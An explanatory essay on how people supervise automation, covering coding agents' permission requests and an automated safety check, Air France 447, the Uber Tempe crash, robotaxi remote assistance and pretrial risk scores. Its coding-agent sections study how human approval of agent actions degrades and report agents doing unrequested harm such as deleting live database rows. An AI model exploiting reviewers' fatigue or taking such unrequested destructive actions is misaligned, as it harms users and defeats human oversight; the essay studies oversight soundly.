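A programmer supervising a coding agent gets a stream of small requests, often while busy with something else. They can only say yes or no to each, whereas a doctor who consults a chatbot about one patient can use as much of its opinion as they like.

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software tasks. It can search files, edit them and run commands instead of only suggesting code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller.

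### How an agent asks for permission

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a website's login page is failing. The agent reads the code, forms a guess and proposes a command to test it. Commands can change or delete things, so under manual approval the agent shows the command and waits. The programmer can allow it once, allow it and similar commands from then on, or refuse, in which case the agent usually tries something else. Programmers can also turn off all approval requests.

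Requests for approval add up quickly. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, covers roughly 400,000 sessions with the company's Claude Code, one of the most popular coding agents. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, though not every action needs permission.

A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so reviewing the code doesn't replace reading the agent's requests for approval. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that those who reviewed code carefully weren't significantly more careful with requests. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others.

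### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The agent sometimes proposes a plan for a whole task before starting, and users reject 39% of those plans.

The 97% is hard to interpret by itself. Most requests are harmless, and if 99% of them were, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The figure also leaves out many of the people who are most tired of being asked. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests turned off. An experimenter has to show people a request they should refuse to find out whether they are reading.

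### One dangerous command each

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.)

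Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, its automated check, in which a model examines each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode stopped 89.0%. Anthropic also reports the number that only one of them stopped, and the other figures in the table can be found by subtraction.

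| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command runs only when neither the person nor the machine objects, the two together stop 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. That is technically synergy, but the person stops only six commands that the machine would miss, a gain of 0.6 percentage points, and has to read every request to do it.

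The six are also fewer than they should be. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 commands that it allowed, which is about 16. Whatever made a command look harmless to the check probably made it look harmless to people too. (All these figures are for dangerous commands. A pair in which either side can block also gets the false alarms of both.)

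The number of commands stopped depends heavily on who makes the final decision. If the check only referred suspicious commands to the testers, and they judged them as they did in the experiment, the check and testers together would stop at most 143 commands instead of 943. A warning would presumably make some people look again, but asking them about fewer commands may not.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven. Others saw only ten actions that a model had referred to them, including all seven, and blocked 53.9%, so the model's referrals did not visibly improve protection. The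 requests described each action neutrally, though, and an explicit warning might have worked better.

Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful than programmers who were. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, so they may have caught more than a programmer would in ordinary work. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product. Still, programmers protecting their own code would have to stop more than six times as many commands as the testers did to match the check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe, but points out that the check would still have let 11% of the commands through.

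### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm the agent had done in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for flagged sessions with the automated check.

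This is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody assigned the sessions at random. People may prefer to approve each step when the work is risky, and risky work goes badly more often under any system.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose the systems flag 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automated ones. The same percentages would then mean about six harmful manual sessions and seven harmful automated ones, so the automated check would be slightly worse. There is no particular reason to think the flagging was this uneven, but the published percentages don't rule it out.

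### Why approval gets easier to give

Early in a session, the testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more requests, they stopped about 5%, while the check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different testers. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start.

Programmers describe the same decline in themselves, however. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Others blamed deadlines. Salerno and colleagues warn that a system that learns from past approvals could therefore treat approvals given out of tiredness as preferences.

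Something similar may happen over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. The reviewers approved 30.1% of it in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last tenth. Approval of human-written code did not rise in the same projects, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, in which case it deserved more approvals and fewer comments.

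Psychologists have studied declining attention since the 1940s, when Mackworth asked people to watch or listen for occasional brief signals. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, describe how detection fell after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Researchers still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling signals from other events, demand more evidence before reporting one, or stop looking.

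Knowing about the dangers of coding agents doesn't seem to make programmers more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how much and how long they had used agents.

Mackworth's task involved long passive monitoring, which is more like flying on autopilot than approving an agent's actions, because a permission request stays on the screen until someone answers it. Approving requests is closer to searching for something rare, such as a weapon in airport luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when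 only 1% did.

According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, this happens mainly because people demand more evidence before they report a target, and much less because they get worse at seeing it. Some of this is reasonable. In the odds rule used earlier for X-rays, evidence multiplies the odds by a factor. Someone who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should refuse a request when

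factor > (harmless requests per dangerous one) × (cost of a needless refusal ÷ cost of a missed danger).

To justify a refusal, the evidence has to be more likely to appear with a dangerous request than with a safe one. If missing a danger and refusing needlessly are equally harmful, it has to be more than 99 times as likely when one request in 100 is dangerous, but only more than 1 times as likely when half are. If missing a danger does 99 times as much harm as refusing needlessly, the threshold for one in 100 falls to 1. Deleting a company's database does far more than 99 times as much harm as a short delay, so programmers should refuse on quite slight evidence.

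Programmers spend time and effort every time they check a request carefully, but they very rarely experience the harm from missing a dangerous one. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading each one properly takes ten seconds. Finding the dangerous one then takes nearly three hours of reading. That time may well be worthwhile for the company, but it seems unproductive to the programmer. Refusing a request also interrupts the task, and the agent's next proposal may need checking too.

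Lack of feedback is a less straightforward explanation. Programmers rarely find out whether an approval was correct, and feedback helped in Mackworth's experiments. But Caruso and colleagues describe several studies in which people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback, probably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. Seeing the task continue after an approval may have the same effect, even though nobody has checked that the command was safe.

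Feedback on planted targets is more promising. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed known targets into a search task and told people afterwards how they had done. People missed fewer rare targets as a result. An agent could show an occasional fake request, much as Anthropic's vendor did, and tell the programmer afterwards that it was fake. But the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the real ones, so fake deletion requests might not help people notice a leaked password.

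Yan's participants blocked about 60% of the actions that went too far. This fits the rarity explanation, because such actions were common in the study, making up seven of the 18. But participants also read plain descriptions instead of commands and answered at most 18 requests, and any of these differences could have helped.

### Why plans get more scrutiny

A plan describes what the agent will do, and the programmer usually has an opinion about that. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out. Programmers reviewing a plan are therefore judging something they have thought about, whereas the commands they approve involve decisions they have mostly left to the agent.

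The effects of a command are also harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 31, the request for approval was uninformative because it showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a script can be a few words long and not show what the script contains. In 80 reports, users were approving everything automatically.

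Programmers also review a plan before the work starts, when they have time to change it and would lose less work by doing so. A request to approve a command comes during the work, and another may follow ten seconds later.

This makes it plausible that people read plans more carefully, but the gap between 39% and 3% overstates the difference in attention. Someone may reject a safe plan because they would like a simpler one. A harmless command usually has much less to dislike, so even an attentive reviewer would reject more plans than commands.

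Showing programmers what a command will do might lead them to check individual requests more carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line displays of code changes) were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands, without careful checking. They suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and propose that agents preview which files an action will touch and how. No one has yet tested whether such previews lead to better decisions or only to more confident ones.

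### Approving less and interrupting more

Programmers can also supervise an agent by watching it work and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how this supervision changes as Claude Code users gain experience. A turn here is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without any manual approval | about 20% | over 40% |
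| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it stops more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. The most common reason is to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops are to ask for approval.

People may give up oversight as they tire of the requests, which fits the testers' decline and the interviews with programmers. Anthropic favors the explanation that experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the work, ready to intervene when something goes wrong. If these users had stopped paying attention, they should interrupt less, but they interrupt nearly twice as often.

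The rise in interruptions is evidence of monitoring, but it has other possible causes. Users who have turned off approval requests can no longer refuse a bad step when asked, so they have to interrupt to stop it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. And the people who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, so they may have worked differently from the start.

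How closely programmers supervise agents probably varies, sometimes even for the same person. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues that allowed several answers, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, and 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring.

People mostly interrupt agents to correct their work, and less often to prevent damage. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

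Monitoring works much better for catching a misguided approach than for preventing a deletion. A misguided approach takes minutes to unfold and leaves a trail of changes, so a programmer who checks the screen occasionally has a fair chance of catching it, while a deletion can finish before anyone has read the command. Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test the result before releasing it, and Anthropic cautions that the shift to monitoring may be slower or look different in other fields.

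In a wider sample of about a million actions by agents running on its models, Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model made these judgements, often without seeing the whole system. Noticing a mistake late is usually only a nuisance if the action can be reversed, but a person or an automated check needs to decide on irreversible actions beforehand.

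Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems, even though the company's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands. A programmer who gets one request a week, about a system they know well and would have to repair, is in a very different position from a tester answering the fiftieth request of the session. It would be worth repeating the experiment with requests that rare.

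## Pilots and drivers taking control back from automation

An aircraft or car keeps moving when its automation can no longer handle a situation, unlike a coding agent, which can pause until a person approves its next action. The pilot or driver may therefore have only seconds to notice the request to take over, work out what is happening, choose an action and carry it out.

The hardest part of taking back control is often working out what is happening. A pilot who has been supervising an autopilot has to find out the speed, the height and what the aircraft did a moment ago while the situation is changing, whereas one who has been flying by hand already knows these things. Automation also tends to hand over at a bad moment, when something unusual has happened.

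### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air-accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from recorders that lay on the seabed for nearly two years.

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot then disconnected.

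| Time since disconnection | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One co-pilot says "I have the controls" and pulls the nose up |
| 5 seconds | The stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The airspeed on the left display becomes valid again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns, and the warning stops within seconds |
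| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The co-pilot pushes the nose down, and the warning restarts |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

A wing stalls and loses lift when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots recover by pushing the nose down. The A330's computers normally prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Without consistent airspeed readings, they switch to a simpler mode that warns of a stall but does not prevent one.

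The co-pilot at the controls had to correct a roll to the right, but in this mode the aircraft would have stayed nearly level in pitch by itself. He also raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The BEA finds his first pull on the stick fairly easy to explain, since the disconnection startled him and the faulty readings made the aircraft seem to have dropped about 300 feet. It has no firm explanation for why he kept pulling. The other co-pilot told him several times to descend, but could not easily see what he was doing with his stick.

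### A warning that stopped when the stall got worse

The stall warning depends on the angle of attack, and the sensors that measure this angle need enough airflow to work. To avoid false alarms, the computers discard the sensors' readings when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. In the stall, the measured speeds fell below that limit, so the warning stopped even though the angle of attack was over 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

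When the co-pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, he seems to have reacted by pulling the nose up, which silenced it. Anyone judging their actions by the warning would have concluded that pulling up was right and pushing down was wrong.

This made the captain's task harder, although it did not cause the stall and the BEA thinks it was probably too late to recover by then. He came back to a falling aircraft without having seen how the trouble began, and the warning stopped almost as soon as he arrived.

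### What the crew understood

Both co-pilots said within seconds that something was wrong with the airspeed, but neither called for the procedure that deals with it. Nobody in the cockpit mentioned the stall warning. The BEA concludes that the crew never understood that they were stalling.

The cockpit displays and alarms were of little help to the crew. The computers had detected the inconsistent airspeeds, but the messages on the central display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, disappeared and came back several times, and at one point guided the crew toward a nose-up attitude when they needed to descend.

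The co-pilot at the controls may have believed the aircraft was flying too fast. He later said "I have the impression we have speed" and reduced the thrust. He may also have thought an Airbus could not stall, which is true only in the normal mode. The BEA offers these as possibilities, because a recorder cannot show what a pilot was thinking.

Other crews had also misunderstood this failure. In the earlier cases the BEA studied, almost every crew that heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant, and no crew carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. They avoided an accident because they stayed close to their flight path and did not make the same long climb.

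### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's only operator, who was behind the wheel to supervise the automation, did not notice the danger until about a second before impact. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes what the system recorded.

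| Seconds before impact | The system | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Looking down, no alert |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) labels her "other" and predicts that she will stay still | Looking down, no alert |
| 4.2 | Label changes to vehicle | Looking down, no alert |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Label alternates between vehicle and "other" | Looking down, no alert |
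| 2.6 | Label changes to bicycle | Looking down, no alert |
| 1.5 | Label returns to "other", partly in the car's path, and the system plans to steer around her | Looking down, no alert |
| 1.2 | Label returns to bicycle, now fully in the car's path, and the system holds back braking for a second | Looks up about 1 second before impact, no alert |
| 0.2 | The car begins a gentle slowdown | An alert sounds |
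| 0.02 | | Begins steering left |

The system never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, though some press accounts say it did. Each time it changed her label, it discarded the record of her movement and had to predict her path from scratch. Fortune (2019) reports that the system was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking violently for hazards that were not there. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, leaving the operator to intervene. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking.

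By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 45 mph and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 1.4 seconds at 45 mph. To stop in time, the operator therefore had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before the car would otherwise have reached Herzberg. Someone watching the road who saw her when the radar first detected her would have had about four seconds to react. When the software recognised the emergency, it was too late to stop, but braking hard at once would still have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to under 20.

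The NTSB names the operator's distraction by a phone as the probable cause of the crash, and says that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. It also blames Uber for doing too little about automation complacency, which is paying less attention to a machine because it usually works. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut test operators from two per car to one, according to Streetsblog USA, so nobody else was in the car to notice that the operator had stopped watching.

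### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why automating industrial processes can make the human operator's problems worse. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. Those conditions demand the most skill, but an operator who rarely controls the process by hand gets little practice. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use.

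In the meantime, the operator's job is to watch. People are bad at watching for rare events, as the earlier experiments on declining attention showed. Bainbridge adds that engineers often install a machine because it does a job better than a person, and then ask a person to check its work.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that the most reliable automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. The three pilots of Air France flight 447 had more than 20,000 flying hours between them. Yet neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in handling unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew a stall was coming.

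The Tempe crash fits only part of this argument. The operator had the ordinary driving skill needed to brake for a pedestrian but failed to watch the road.

Automation can improve safety even if it makes people worse at taking over. Suppose pilots flying by hand face 100 dangerous situations and mishandle 2% of them, causing two accidents. If automation leaves only five such situations, but pilots who are out of practice mishandle 20% of them, there will be one accident. That accident will look like the pilot's fault.

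### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the driver first acts. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Takeover time averaged about 2.7 seconds across experimental conditions, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

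Drivers took longer to take back control when they were holding a device such as a phone, or doing something else they had to look at. They also took longer when the request was visual, with no sound or vibration, and when they had not yet experienced a takeover in the experiment. They were faster when the situation was urgent. In conditions with longer average times, drivers' times also varied more, so the average is a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers took.

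Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when they were under no time pressure.

A later meta-analysis, *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022), combined 51 experiments and also considered how well drivers took over. Drivers took over less well when they had been doing another task, especially one that used the same abilities as driving, such as looking. There was weak evidence that having less time also made takeovers worse. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover made no difference, at least in the forms that experimenters had tried.

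Takeover times can make takeovers look easier than they are. The co-pilot of flight 447 took the controls almost immediately, so his takeover time would have been excellent. Many of the experiments also use simulators, where participants have good reason to expect something to happen.

In the Tempe crash, an average driver would have needed about four seconds' warning, 2.7 to react and 1.4 to stop. Four seconds before impact, the software still classified Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path, so a better alert would not have helped without better detection.

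### When the driver does not respond

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, sets out what a car must do if its driver ignores a request to take back control. It covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive on motorways and similar roads without the driver constantly supervising. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The car has to check that the driver is available by detecting signs such as eye movements or use of the controls. If it detects too few, it gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must prompt the driver to take over.

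The request to take over must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver has still not taken control ten seconds after the request began, the car can start what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stops or the driver takes over. The car can start this manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure.

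The system therefore has to keep driving after it signals the driver to take over. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop at that rate of braking, so the system must be able to control the car without the driver for more than half a kilometre. The autopilot on flight 447 stopped flying the plane as soon as it handed over to the pilots, and the Uber car gave its operator a fifth of a second's warning.

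A ten-second deadline is well above the average takeover time, although some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have missed it. Stopping in a motorway lane is itself dangerous. A driver who responds quickly but has misunderstood the situation is a harder problem, because the car then gives control to someone who isn't ready.

### Driverless cars that ask for help

A driverless taxi has no driver to call on, so it gets help from a remote worker. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, describes its system in *Advice, not control* (2026). The car sends a specific question and can use or reject the worker's answer. Workers do not monitor cars continuously. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

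About half of Waymo's remote assistance workers are in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Some of the American staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a traffic lane. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Congress this had happened only in training. Tesla's remote workers have more control and can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a comparison of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. None of the seven would disclose how often its cars request help.

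This is the advice arrangement turned round, with a person advising and a machine deciding, and it can fail in the same way. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked whether the bus had its signals on. A worker in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car had been right to stop and gave up a right action for a wrong one. (Five other vehicles passed the bus too.)

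All seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. The Austin case shows that this safeguard can fail. This is because a car requests advice when its software is uncertain, which is also when the software is poorly placed to detect a wrong answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across almost a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Reports at the time said the cars were stuck because their requests for confirmation had piled up.

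Waymo's account largely confirms this. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

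According to a later filing by Waymo (2026) to California's Public Utilities Commission, the first signal failures, around noon, caused the company's cars little trouble. Requests began to far exceed their usual number at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

The number of cars that got stuck is less clear. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The larger figure probably comes from Waymo's count of 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, which could include several stops by the same car. Waymo has not said how many of those stops were due to unanswered requests, and some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

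More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 needed someone to move the car. This matches the authority's count of at least 63. But even a few stuck cars can do serious harm. The authority says at least three obstructed emergency services and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The evidence mostly supports him. It was reasonable for each car to stop and request help, but too many cars did so at the same time.

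### One watcher or a shared pool

A pilot or test operator watches one machine, so the main risk is that their attention or skill will fail. A remote worker in a shared pool does not have to stay alert to an uneventful road, because each request arrives as a specific question. But the worker does not know what the car has just been doing and has to understand the scene from scratch each time. There may also be too few workers to handle all the requests.

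Sharing workers among cars works well when the cars need help at different times. Suppose 70 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, only 50 requests arrive each minute, and hardly any car waits.

Now suppose that a power cut makes 829 of those cars ask after every five minutes of driving. About 200 requests a minute would arrive at first, and a queue would form. It would stop growing only because waiting cars don't send new requests, and by then each request would keep a car stationary for about three minutes. If the same cars asked every ten minutes instead, about 120 requests would arrive each minute, and the queue would almost disappear. (The rates are invented, since the companies keep the real ones secret.)

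A modest change in how often cars request help can therefore make the difference between almost no delay and blocked streets. A rule that decides separately for each car whether to request help does not account for this, just as a deferral rule can send radiologists more scans than they have time to read. Some robotaxis were also blocking others that night, as the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out at Stanford CIS, so workers may have to free them in a particular order.

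Markey's office is concerned about the time a signal takes to travel between car and worker, which averages between 100 and 300 milliseconds at most of the companies that reported it. This delay matters a great deal when a worker is driving the car remotely, but when a stationary car is waiting for a worker to answer a question, it matters far less than minutes spent in a queue.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as having a power cut so that cars there send fewer requests. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes some of the human checks. One person's decision to mark an area affects every car in it, so a mistake could affect many more cars than a wrong answer to a single request.

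## Judges who can overrule a risk score, and laws that require such a person

It is hard to tell whether judges improve on a risk score when they overrule it. A judge who jails someone before trial rarely finds out whether that was a mistake, because no one can observe whether the person would have stayed out of trouble if released. Mistakes are easier to check in some other settings. For example, when a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no signals on, a camera could show the mistake.

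### How a pretrial risk score works

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. The judge mainly considers whether the person will come back to court and whether the police will arrest them again in the meantime.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool funded by the foundation Arnold Ventures, estimates these risks from nine factors, which cover the person's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race or gender. It uses a points table much like Burgess's for parole in the 1920s. For the risk of a new crime, being 22 or younger adds 2 points, having another case pending adds 3, and an earlier misdemeanour conviction adds 1. A 21-year-old with a pending case and one such conviction has 6 of a possible 13 points, which converts to 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. The PSA also gives a score for missing court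 and a flag for violent crime.

A second table turns the PSA's scores into a recommendation. Each county adapts this table, and so chooses how much risk is too much. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, where the person pays nothing, and cash bail, where they must deposit money to be released. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* explains that court commissioners, who act as judges at first hearings, may use the scores but don't have to follow them.

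Judges often see more than the score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reproduces a report from a large mid-Atlantic city that uses a different tool. The defendant scored 4 out of 6 for risk of a new crime and 5 for risk of missing court, and the recommendation was release with regular in-person check-ins. The same page described the defendant as homeless, with signs of mental illness, and a court officer had recommended a harsher decision. Any of these facts could be a good reason to overrule the score, or could worry people without predicting much.

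### Outcomes that nobody sees

To tell whether a judge was right to overrule the score, a researcher needs to know what the person would have done if released. The records show this only for people whom judges released, a limitation that researchers call the selective labels problem.

Suppose 100 people have identical scores. A judge talks to them, releases 60 and detains the 40 who seem riskiest.

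| | People | Would be arrested again if released | Do the records show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 60 | 6 (10%) | Yes |
| Detained | 40 | 14 (35%) | No |
| Everyone | 100 | 20 (20%) | No |

A machine trained on these records will estimate the risk at 10%, half the true figure. It will look well calibrated when tested on other people the judge released, because about 10% of them will be arrested too. If the court then lets the machine decide, and it releases all 100 people, 20 will be arrested instead of the expected 10.

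In this example, the judge's skill causes the machine's error. If the judge had detained 40 people at random, those released would have been typical of the whole group, and the machine would have learned the right rate. The records alone can't show which of these happened. (An arrest is also only a rough sign of a crime, since it depends on where the police look, and in predictive policing this can become a loop.)

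The most cautious response is to calculate the best and worst cases. If none of the 40 detained people would have been arrested, the total is 6 in 100, and if all of them would have been, it is 46. Such ranges are often too wide to be useful. Angelova and colleagues calculated one for real bail decisions and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

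Narrower answers require assumptions, such as that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded facts. This fails whenever judges act on something researchers can't see. *Triage Score* (2026) makes a similar assumption for a randomised trial in Utah, where it is more believable because the researchers had all the information available to the judges, including the affidavits setting out the grounds for each arrest. They used generative AI to take the affidavits into account.

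Another remedy is to compare strict and lenient judges. Suppose a second judge gets a similar group of 100 people and releases 80, of whom 12, or 15%, are arrested again. As the share released rises from 60% to 80%, the arrest rate rises from 10% to 15%. If the rate keeps rising in a straight line, it will reach 20% when everyone is released, which is the true figure for the whole group.

This works only if both judges get similar cases, as they should where courts assign judges more or less at random. The pattern also has to continue beyond the most lenient judge. If all 20 people that judge detained were certain to be arrested, the true rate would be 32%. The method is therefore most reliable where some judges release nearly everyone. Many studies that compare judges in this way also assume, in effect, that all judges are equally good at spotting risk. Angelova and colleagues have to avoid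 this assumption because they want to measure skill.

A third remedy is to show the score to judges in some cases and hide it in others, at random.

### Judges with and without the score in Dane County

Dane County ran this experiment from mid-2017 until the end of 2019. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases. One of the colleagues, the statistician Kosuke Imai, had led an earlier analysis of the same experiment.

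| Recommendation and decision | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Recommendation cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Recommendation signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges agreed with the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and in 76% when they saw it, so most of the agreement in the second group would have happened anyway. They set cash bail in about 25% of cases either way, though seeing the score slightly changed who got it. Following the recommendations would have meant cash bail in 36% of cases.

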